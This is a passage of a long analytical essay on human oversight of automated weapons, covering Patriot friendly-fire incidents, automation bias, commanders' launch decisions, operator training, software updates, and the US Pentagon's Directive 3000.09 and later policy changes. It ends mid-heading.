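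Lack of practice makes it harder for operators to act in the short time they have. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens, so when something does, they are slow to notice it and work out what is going on. Over months, they also lose skills they no longer use because the machine does the task, as some airline pilots have.

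The Army made this worse after the 1991 war by cutting training and putting less experienced soldiers in the crews. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, says that operators need several years to become competent, but the Army tends to reassign them before then. The unusual cases that require a person's judgement are also the hardest to reproduce in a simulator.

A display can mislead operators about how certain the machine is. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol, with no indication that the aircraft had merely met very broad criteria. A display can also mislead people when its data are correct. The Vincennes' Aegis combat system recorded that the airliner was climbing, as a civilian flight would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

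According to *Machine Failing*, an engineer on the project had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare altitudes at different times in their heads or on paper. There is also evidence that the computer reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was landing far away. If so, crew members who asked about the old number received correct information about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

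Operators who get too many alerts become less willing to check them. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS report on a Patriot battery in the 2003 Iraq war, whose operators saw false missile tracks and wondered whether they were "a figment of a computer's imagination". Even a low error rate can make most alerts false. Suppose a system faced that war's nine real missiles and 41,000 flights. If it recognised every missile but misclassified one flight in 1,000, it would raise 41 false alarms, and 82% of its alerts would be wrong. If it misclassified one flight in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms, and roughly 30% of its alerts would be wrong.

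Supervising an automated weapon is difficult whether false alerts are common or rare. When most alerts are false, operators learn to dismiss them and may dismiss a real one. When false alerts are rare, operators learn to trust the machine and may not be checking when it makes a mistake.

Distrusting an automated weapon can be as harmful as trusting it too much. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. No more missiles came, so the order did no harm. In 1991, a Scud that a Patriot failed to intercept had killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. A software timing error caused that failure, not a hesitant crew, but the deaths show what could happen if a crew wrongly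 rejected a warning.

The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which stops Patriot from firing until an operator consents. This prevents attacks that nobody meant to order, which is how Hawley describes the F/A-18 shootdown. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down decided to fire.

### People make the same mistakes without automation

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake made by people rather than a machine. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

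"Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. As with the Patriot operators who shot at the F/A-18, he had several reports that agreed and were all wrong. Replacing software with human observers therefore does not by itself make the evidence independent.

Ramos accepts that AI might have helped him by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. A child crouching by the road on a battlefield street may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that software can calculate probabilities but cannot judge intent. That is plausible, but his own story does not support it very well, because he judged the situation with experienced soldiers beside him and got it wrong. The story is better evidence for keeping people in charge so that someone takes responsibility, as he did when he told his commander at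 once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

The Patriot shootdowns count against his suggestion that autonomous weapons may work in the sky, which he considers uncluttered and predictable. Few civilians fly over a war, but a radar operator may have to pick out one enemy missile among thousands of friendly flights.

More recent mistakes in the air also involved people. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, and its two aviators ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a Navy investigation found that the incident was entirely avoidable and that the ship's captain had "low situational awareness". Task & Purpose adds that physical and psychological factors may have made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening.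 Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the crew had not helped to plan that day's air strikes and ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during fighting with Iran, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aviators survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports suspicions that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles. If they are right, a trained pilot in a cockpit three times made the same kind of error as a Patriot crew looking at symbols on a screen.

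These cases count against the assumption that human judgement is a reliable standard for measuring machines, but they do not show that machines would do better. Nobody knows how many correct decisions soldiers like Ramos made for each wrong one, or what a machine would have done with the same intercepts and smoke on the ridge.

### What a fair comparison would require

Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on what is counted. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 American engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing* counts three incidents and 12 engagements, or 25%, because it includes an American F-16 whose pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. Measured against 41,000 flights, two shootdowns is about one in 20,000. These rates all describe Patriot and its crews together, so they don't show whether the crews made the machine safer or more dangerous.

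To measure the effect of human supervision, researchers would have to give the same cases, with the same sensor data and time limit, to people working without the software, to the software alone, and to people supervising the software. The people would have to be trained crews, working shifts long enough for boredom to set in, with real threats as rare as they are in war. The researchers would have to count both the wrongful attacks and the missed lawful targets under each arrangement.

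An invented example shows why both errors matter. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft and 20 enemy missiles pass an air-defence battery. The software raises an alert for every missile and, by mistake, for 2% of the aircraft, which makes 40 alerts, half of them false. What happens next depends on who reviews them:

| Who reviews the 40 alerts | Friendly aircraft attacked | Missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
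| Nobody, and the system fires at everything it flags | 20 | 0 |
| A trusting operator, who spots one false alert in ten | 18 | 0 |
| A distrustful operator, who rejects half of all alerts | 10 | 10 |
| An operator with good independent information, who spots 19 in 20 false alerts and wrongly rejects one real one | 1 | 1 |

All three operators have the same power to approve or reject an attack. The trusting operator adds almost nothing to the machine. The distrustful one saves ten aircraft, but whether that is an improvement depends on what the ten missiles hit. Only the operator in the last row makes the battery much safer, because that person has information the software lacks.

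None of the inquiries and experiments described here made the full comparison. Horowitz and Kahn measured how advice changes people's minds. Cummings and Guerlain varied the number of missiles but did not ask anyone to judge whether a target was lawful. Holbrook and colleagues came closest, since they recorded what people decided before and after getting the machine's answer, but their machine answered at random, unlike one that an army would buy. Armed forces may have run better tests in private. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot, for instance, is classified.

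Records from real operations could fill part of the gap if armed forces kept the right ones. The published Patriot figures cover the shots crews took but not the false alerts they recognised and rejected. Hawley mentions only anecdotal reports of "close calls" with friendly aircraft in 1991. Without knowing how many shootdowns crews prevented in 2003, we can't tell whether human supervision hardly worked at all or worked much better than the two famous failures suggest.

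## Preparing operators to decide when a system is appropriate

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to make up for other people's earlier choices. Someone deciding whether to use a weapon at all usually has longer and can refuse before launch. If the weapon cannot be recalled, this is also the last decision a person makes about the attack.

To decide well, an operator or commander needs to know what testers tried the weapon against, how it fails, what it mistakes for a target, what it does when it loses its link, and how today's conditions differ from those in the tests. An accuracy figure can hide all of this. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (*Laws*, 2022) repeats a story, possibly a legend, about software that seemed to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones but was in fact telling sunny skies from cloudy ones. The test score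 alone would not have shown an officer that the software's results depended on the weather.

### Five elements and the questions they raise

Kwik collected what states, campaigners and scholars had written about meaningful human control between 2013 and 2021, and arranged their demands into five elements:

- Awareness means knowing the weapon, the place, and how each will affect the other, including what the enemy may do to interfere.
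- Weaponeering is the military term for choosing the means to produce an effect on a target. At this point the commander can reject the autonomous weapon, which Kwik considers the most powerful form of control anyone has over it.
- Context control covers the weapon's settings, its limits of use, and a live link to an operator if there is one.
- Predictability means that the commander can foresee what the weapon is likely to do.
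- Accountability means that somebody can fairly answer for the result.

The last two follow from the first three. A commander who understands a weapon and restricts its use can largely foresee what it will do, and one who foresaw a bad result and launched anyway has no excuse. Kwik thinks this answers the worry that nobody is to blame when a machine picks the wrong target. It does for reckless launches, but if a commander takes every reasonable precaution and the weapon still hits a bus, there may be nobody to blame.

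Kwik also reports a suggestion that tighter limits can make up for a poor understanding of the weapon. This works up to a point, since someone who can't explain a munition's software can still confine it to ten minutes over an empty sea. But choosing limits also requires some understanding of the weapon. For example, nobody can say how far to keep it from an airport without knowing whether its seeker reacts to airport radars. In earlier work with Tom van Engers, Kwik argued that nobody can lawfully use a weapon too opaque to understand, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion.

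Kwik built the framework from what his sources agreed on, and he did not test whether commanders who follow it make better decisions. He does not supply a checklist, but his elements can be turned into one. Amoroso and Tamburrini write their rules in "if-then" form, which also suits a launch decision: if any answer falls in the right-hand column, then the launch is forbidden.

| Element | Question | Answer that forbids launch |
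|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the weapon | What did testers try it against, and what did it wrongly attack? | Nobody knows, or it attacked something common in the area |
| Awareness of the place | How old is the intelligence, and how do conditions differ from the tests? | Civilians could have arrived since, or nobody has tested it in such conditions |
| Awareness of how they interact | What does it do if it loses its link or the enemy interferes? | It may attack outside its limits |
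| Weaponeering | Could another available weapon do the job as well with less danger to civilians? | Yes |
| Context control | Can the limits keep civilian harm within the law until the weapon stops? | No, and nobody can call it off |
| Predictability | What is the worst strike these limits allow? | An unlawful one, or nobody can say |
| Accountability | Who is making this decision, and what record will show why? | Nobody in particular, or there will be no record |

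### Three launch decisions

Suppose an enemy air-defence radar is 12 kilometres from an airport that still handles relief flights, and a commander has a radar-seeking munition that works without supervision. Some airport radars use frequencies close to those of military radars. If testers never tried the seeker against this airport's type of radar, the commander should not launch.

If they did, and the munition ignored it, the commander still has to ask what the search limits restrict. A munition that stays inside its boundary may still detect signals from well outside it, so the boundary protects the airport only if it also applies to the target's position. That may be hard to enforce, because a sensor that only listens can often judge a signal's direction better than its distance. Jamming may also throw off the munition's navigation. If its position can drift by 2 kilometres an hour and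 its search area ends 5 kilometres from the airport, it could be over the runway after two and a half hours. A one-hour limit would keep it at least 3 kilometres away.

A mistake here could kill people far from the explosion, because controllers might lose track of aircraft about to land. If either the test results or the limits are unsatisfactory, the commander should use a munition with a camera and have an operator confirm the target.

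The second commander wants to send an armed, uncrewed submarine hunter into waters that neutral navies also use. The enemy has three submarines of one class, and a neutral country has two of the same class. If all five are equally likely to be there, a weapon that identifies the class perfectly will still target a neutral submarine 40% of the time. That rules out letting the vessel fire by itself, but the commander can still send it to follow submarines with its weapon locked. A person could unlock the weapon for one submarine after establishing whose it is, for instance because the vessel had followed it from an enemy port. If the communications link fails, the weapon should stay locked. The commander also needs to know what the vessel does when a neutral warship comes close, since an automatic defence could start a fight with a neutral country.

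In the third case, an officer wants to send a swarm against army trucks on a road that refugees are also using. There are 50 refugee vehicles for every six army trucks. Even if the software recognises every army truck and mistakes only 2% of the refugee vehicles for one, it will propose one refugee vehicle as a target for every six army trucks. The error rate could be much higher if the software was not tested on tractors pulling families and furniture. Some correctly identified trucks may also be unlawful targets, because refugees may be riding in them or walking beside them.

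The drones should therefore not choose targets on that road. They could follow the trucks until the trucks turn off towards a depot, where an operator with a live picture could approve each strike. If the link is too poor for that, the officer should send unarmed drones or none.

Kwik describes weaponeering as a choice between using a weapon and rejecting it. In these cases the commander can also use the machine to search or follow while withholding permission to attack.

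### Training that makes the weapon fail

The best recent evidence on military education comes from West Point, the US Army's academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets classify aircraft as friendly or hostile within ten seconds. An AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers. The study compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of the public in nine countries.

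In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups estimates 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The cadets identified 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, compared with the public's 52%, and people who are close to guessing have more reason to take advice. But the difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores. The public also took the test three years earlier, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

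Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the public (45.1%). These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the analysis seems to include many cases in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them.

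Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Future officers can evidently take account of testing, which bears directly on launch decisions. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so responding to it did not help the cadets. An exaggerated test report might mislead a well-trained officer more than an untrained one.

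Exercises in which the weapon always works can also do harm. According to research that Kahn and colleagues review, people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes what people can learn from failures in software that fought a simulated battle. Researchers planted specific faults in the software. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood such a fault made better choices about when to use the software, and could avoid this one by drawing the enemy out of that corner.

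A crew that has seen its munition mistake bulldozers for tanks can keep it away from building sites, although real weapons seldom fail in such a clear pattern.

Operators should see these failures early in a course. *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites two studies in which people who began with an overconfident system kept misjudging when to rely on it, even after its confidence became accurate. People may also carry high expectations from one task to a substantially different one, according to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026). An operator who has used a reliable radar-seeking munition therefore needs to see a truck-seeking one fail before using it in war.

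Instructors can teach operators about a system's failures only if testers have found them in time. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that late testing of new naval vessels can leave sailors to discover a vessel's limits in exercises or on its first deployment. If the vessel is armed and uncrewed, its operators might first learn of a limit when it attacks the wrong ship.

### What a display can add

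The evidence is mixed on whether people decide better when they can see how confident an AI is. In an experiment in *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But in one study reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), confidence scores did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another, hedged wording made people accept fewer of the AI's answers without making their decisions more accurate.

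The difference may lie in what people can do with the warning. An operator who sees "truck, 60%" needs a way to get information the software lacks, such as a second camera or a call to nearby troops. Otherwise the number mostly makes the operator hesitate. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low confidence scores in breast cancer care reduced trust in the AI but also made diagnosis take longer. A drone operator with a queue of proposed targets may not have that extra time.

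*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) raises the further worry that people's confidence in their own judgement may move towards the machine's confidence without their judgement improving. As a precaution, operators could record their own view before seeing the software's.

Explanations have a weaker record than confidence scores. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions, and persuasive ones made them take longer to decide, but accuracy did not improve. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) proposes combining human and AI confidence scores when assessing proportionality, and reports good results on a modelled case. This does not show that officers in combat would judge better, and no confidence score can determine how much a radar matters to a campaign.

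A weapon's past accuracy may be more useful to operators than its stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that whether people accept an AI's advice depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the confidence it states. A screen could show, for example, that the software was right about seven of the last ten vehicles it identified in rain.

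Software can show the age of information without having to assess itself. If a reconnaissance drone saw a bus ten minutes ago and the bus travels at up to 50 km/h, it could now be anywhere within about 8 kilometres, so the map should show a widening circle rather than a dot. Published trials of such displays with weapon crews are hard to find, but the circle would at least keep an old position from looking like a current one.

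### Limits, cancellation and the freedom to refuse

Limits that software enforces do not depend on anyone staying alert. But designers have to provide them, and Kwik points out that a commander must reject a weapon that lacks a setting the law would require for the mission. The software will also enforce mistakes, such as a wrong coordinate, so a second person should independently check the area, the deadline and the list of targets.

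Operators need to practise cancelling attacks because a cancel order can fail in ways that are not obvious from the control screen. Suppose an operator orders 20 drones to stop, and each has a 95% chance of receiving the order. If these chances are independent, all 20 will receive it only 36% of the time. A crew that has rehearsed under jamming will know roughly how often cancel orders fail and how many seconds they take.

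Designers could instead program each drone to stop its attack when it loses its operators' signal, like a mine that switches itself off when the signal ends. The enemy could then stop an attack by jamming the signal, but that risk is often worth accepting when civilians are nearby.

Commanders control a launch only if they can refuse it without ruining their careers. Public evidence on whether they can is scarce, and their incentives are mixed. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues finds that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. But a commander whose refusal let a missile battery escape must answer to a superior, while a risky launch that happened to harm nobody may attract no attention. An armed force could let officers record a refusal and their reasons, and have someone outside their chain of command review it. Officers who refused in good faith would face no penalty,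 even if the reviewer disagreed. The reviews would also identify any officers who refused too readily.

Reviews should also cover the missions that went ahead. Kwik added this step to his framework because the literature on human control rarely mentions it, though armed forces already assess their strikes. Reviewers need to compare what the commander expected with what happened, including near misses and attacks that an operator cancelled.

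### When an update changes the weapon

All this experience is with a particular version of the software. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed that people can do worse with an AI after an update makes it more accurate. They paid people online to sort objects with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. For each object, people could accept the AI's answer or do the work themselves at a cost, so they earned more by learning where the AI went wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, some people got a version that was right 85% of the time but made new kinds of mistake. They did worse than people whose AI stayed the same, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

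Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old software in a munition correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 recorded objects, and the new software 950. The new version gets 880 of the original 900 right, so its compatibility with the old version is 880/900, or 98%. It corrects 70 old errors and makes 20 new ones. Suppose also that an experienced operator used to catch all 100 of the old errors. That operator still catches the 30 that remain, but not the 20 new ones, which might all be misclassified tractors. The update halves the software's errors but increases the number that get past the operator from zero to 20.

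Ordinary retraining can make a system fail on cases it used to get right. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a model that predicted deaths in hospital, the new version was better overall but got only 40% of the old version's correct cases right. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training. This can be done with little loss of accuracy at first, but the loss can grow as the new version is made to match more of the old version's correct answers.

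*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the danger is greatest for people who know a system well and trust it. In a weapons unit, these are likely to be the operators whom others ask for advice.

People also tend to assume that an update improves a system. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had volunteers correct a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, then judge whether the updated agent was better. The volunteers judged most accurately after watching the two versions side by side in a situation where the versions' results differed most. The task was far simpler than a weapon's, but the method would also apply to weapons. Before using an update, a crew could watch both versions classify the objects on which they disagree, starting with those common in the area where the crew will fight.

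### When to retest, and whether a war leaves time for it

How much work a change requires should depend on what it affects:

| Change | Before the next use |
|---|---|
| Screen layout | Brief the crews |
| Navigation, or behaviour after losing the link | Test that function and rehearse it |
| How the software recognises or ranks targets | Rerun the recorded test cases, show crews the differences and retrain them |
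| A new region, season or enemy decoy, with the same software | Test in those conditions, or tighten the limits |
| A wrong or unexplained strike | Suspend the function until someone has explained it |

If a weapon keeps learning in the field, every mission may change it, so earlier tests may no longer show how it will behave. Kwik notes that commanders may want to switch this learning off because it makes the weapon less predictable.

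Many officers would object that an army at war cannot work like this. Ukrainian and Russian engineers change their drones constantly to get round each other's jamming, and a week's delay may lead to deaths. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), by the American auditor GAO, also calls the US Navy's need for uncrewed systems urgent. Navy Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that without rapid action the Navy "risks not meeting the fleet's urgent needs". But GAO's report attributes the Navy's problems to leadership and organisation, so it does not show that careful testing is holding the Navy back.

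Some of the checks are also quick. Software that takes a second to classify each of 1,000 recorded objects will finish in about 17 minutes, and a crew can watch the 20 new errors in one short sitting. Collecting the recordings and testing the weapon in the field take much longer, but an army can do much of that before it needs the update. Units that have not yet retrained can keep the old version.

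If an update is urgent, a commander can use it immediately with tighter limits until testing is finished, such as requiring an operator to approve every target. Operators can't approve targets if jamming cuts their links to the drones before the drones find one. The commander then has to choose between an old version that may not work and a new one that nobody has properly tested, and should choose the new one only where there are no civilians it could hit.

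## The Pentagon's rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment"

American forces must follow Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, when they use an updated weapon. Once a weapon is in service, testers must check that changes to its software have not weakened critical safety features. An autonomous weapon may also need new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. An update to get round a new jammer, like those Ukrainian engineers make, could therefore need approval from officials in Washington.

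The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, after its ten-year term had run out. According to Lawfare, officials mainly wanted to make it clearer, because it had caused confusion even inside the department. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, as saying the new version was "not a major policy change".

### A person need not approve each strike

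The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The rule is a design requirement, which engineers meet by giving people the means to exercise judgment. A separate paragraph requires whoever authorises or operates the weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. Because the rule mentions commanders as well as operators, an officer may exercise that judgment hours before the strike, by choosing the area and the deadline. The rule also concerns judgment over the use of force in general, not over each target.

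The rest of the directive supports this reading, because it sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapon systems. That procedure would make no sense if a person had to approve every strike.

Officials sometimes describe the policy differently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong if "in the loop" has its usual meaning. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and that the phrase never appears in the department's policy. It does not appear in the 2023 text either. The official may have meant that a person always activates the weapon, which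 is also true of sea mines.

According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the American military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. This also goes too far, because the directive sets out how such weapons can be approved but does not disclose whether any have been. Just Security notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying them, and that some projects could eventually produce one, such as Project Whiplash, which aims to build armed jet skis that steer themselves.

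### Testing, displays and training

Before using a weapon, the armed forces must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. During the tests, they must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which matters most for swarms.

The tests must also give enough confidence that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A munition that has lost its link would have to stop. This helps guard against a weapon drifting out of its search area, but the directive sets no maximum area or time. A munition that searches a whole province for a week would meet this requirement if its commander intended it to.

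Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, such a display might have warned the officer that readying a launcher would make it fire.

Each military service must certify that its operators have been trained on the weapon and in exercising appropriate judgement. The training must cover the weapon's limitations, including what the enemy may do to it. This is close to what a commander needs to know before deciding whether to launch. However, the directive does not specify how long the training should last, what operators must be able to do afterwards, or whether they should see the weapon fail.

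The rule also does not specify how reliable a weapon must be. The armed forces must reduce the risk of "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels, but they do not have to avoid all risk "by never engaging targets". Unintended engagements include attacks on things the commander did not mean to hit and attacks that cause unacceptable harm to bystanders. If a Harpy dives at an enemy radar beside a clinic, the strike may count as unintended because of the harm to patients, even though the radar is the kind of object the commander wanted to destroy.

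### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three officials before formal development starts and from three before the armed forces put them into use. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both decisions. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

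At the first review, they check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps the attack within its limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a preliminary legal review and a testing plan. By the second review, developers must have demonstrated that people can exercise judgement with the finished weapon, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.

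Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to choose their own targets;
- autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

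These weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review. The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense when missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. But Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify, and the 2003 shootdowns show that human supervision of that mode may achieve little.

The directive uses the military's general definition of equipment and does not explain how to treat crewed vehicles. An aircraft is equipment, but shooting it down may kill its crew. The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is broader than the one for crewed ships, because the attack need not be sudden or massed. The US Navy might therefore need no senior review to put a supervised weapon that fires by itself on a vessel that follows submarines, even though a mistaken shot could start a war.

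In an emergency, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the requirement to design for human judgement or the duty to test.

Combatant commanders, who run American operations in the field, need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon or use it in a way that would have required review. A unit that switched off the confirmation step on a semi-autonomous drone without such approval would break this rule. But outsiders have little chance of finding out. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review or would in the future.

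### Six cases under the directive

If American forces used the following weapons and vessels, the directive would treat them like this:

| Weapon or vessel | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A Harpy-type munition that searches for radars unsupervised | Autonomous | Yes |
| A drone that uses terminal guidance to reach a target its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
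| An unarmed submarine tracker, such as Sea Hunter | Outside the directive | No |
| A mine that releases a torpedo, such as CAPTOR | Outside the directive | No |
| A swarm sent against a particular formation its operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| A swarm that looks for its own targets in an area | Autonomous | Yes |

A Harpy fitted with a data link would still need review if it kept its autonomous mode. The Mini Harpy would also need review if its "automatic search and engagement" can work without an operator choosing the target. A weapon's makers cannot avoid review by promising that crews will normally choose the targets themselves.

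For a swarm, the answer depends on both the order and the software. Just Security's example of tanks that scatter before the drones arrive falls between the last two rows. If the swarm searches for the tanks and attacks them unlawfully, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

Excluding unarmed vessels is reasonable in a policy about using force, though following a submarine can be dangerous in itself. Excluding mines is harder to defend. The directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so it would cover a torpedo that an uncrewed submarine fired in response to an acoustic signature. If a container on the seabed released the same torpedo in response to the same signature, the directive would not apply, because the weapon would be a mine. International law regulates mines separately, but the 1907 convention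 does not fill this gap.

The policy also excludes software that is not part of a weapon system. Suppose a program searches surveillance pictures and recommends 50 buildings to attack, and an officer approves them in ten minutes. Missiles fired at them count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets, even though the software did most of the selecting. Just Security warns that autonomy may increasingly lie in networks of connected systems instead of in the weapon, and calls on the Pentagon to explain how its definitions apply to them.

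### Why "appropriate" has no stated minimum

The United States left the term open on purpose. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the right amount of human judgement depends on where the weapon operates, what it does, how it might fail and how much time there is. A crew facing a ballistic missile may have seconds, while planners can study a refinery for days. Wood's objections to a strict reading of human control would also apply to a rule that required a person to approve every strike.

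Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having rules, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. The main difficulty is that the directive does not define the minimum level of judgement required. Suppose one officer spends a morning confirming that a road carries only army traffic before sending a munition there, and another sends the same munition to a similar road based on a week-old report. The second officer has clearly exercised less judgement, but the directive provides no way to tell whether it was too little.

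Officials can answer that the law of war sets the minimum, since both officers must take feasible precautions. That requirement would probably rule out the second launch if newer information was available. The answer works less well where the law is disputed, for example over whether a commander who has finished assessing an attack at activation must still be able to influence it afterwards.

Lawyers can make the ban on "excessive" civilian harm more precise by comparing attacks. The Pentagon's reviews could do the same for "appropriate", but the department does not publish them. Publishing a few redacted decisions, including some refusals, would help more than another definition. So would giving examples, as Just Security proposes, of how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be.

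The lack of a clear standard can also hinder the development of autonomous weapons. Lawfare reports that some leaders inside the department took the review for a bureaucratic barrier to building them. Officers who cannot tell what would pass the review may decide not to propose anything.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI and national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required the department to review the directive every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) suggested that this could signal a major change in policy.

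The deadline was 3 September. No updated directive appeared to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest available to the public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it.

The memorandum only hints at what the update should contain. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI quickly, which could mean a shorter senior review. It does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment".

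Read literally, one passage in the memorandum would set a stricter requirement than the directive does. Agencies must ensure that their AI is "controllable", which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. An operator could do that with a supervised swarm, but not with a drone that has lost its link. The Pentagon seems unlikely to read the passage that way, given the memorandum's emphasis on speed.

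### AI that "initiates actions"

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

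The chapter describes what may come and does not by itself authorise any weapon. Directive 3000.09 still requires senior approval for an autonomous weapon that falls outside the exemptions. The document also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. Planners still expect the person's role to shrink from starting an attack to monitoring it, which matters because Patriot crews have shown how hard monitoring is.

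A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may accurately describe how the department uses its newest software, but it cannot be true of every automated weapon, because Patriot in automatic mode fires unless someone stops it. The official presumably did not count older automation as AI. The statement also does not specify which decisions are "critical", and it describes current practice, which the department could change without breaking the directive.

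### Ten projects under review

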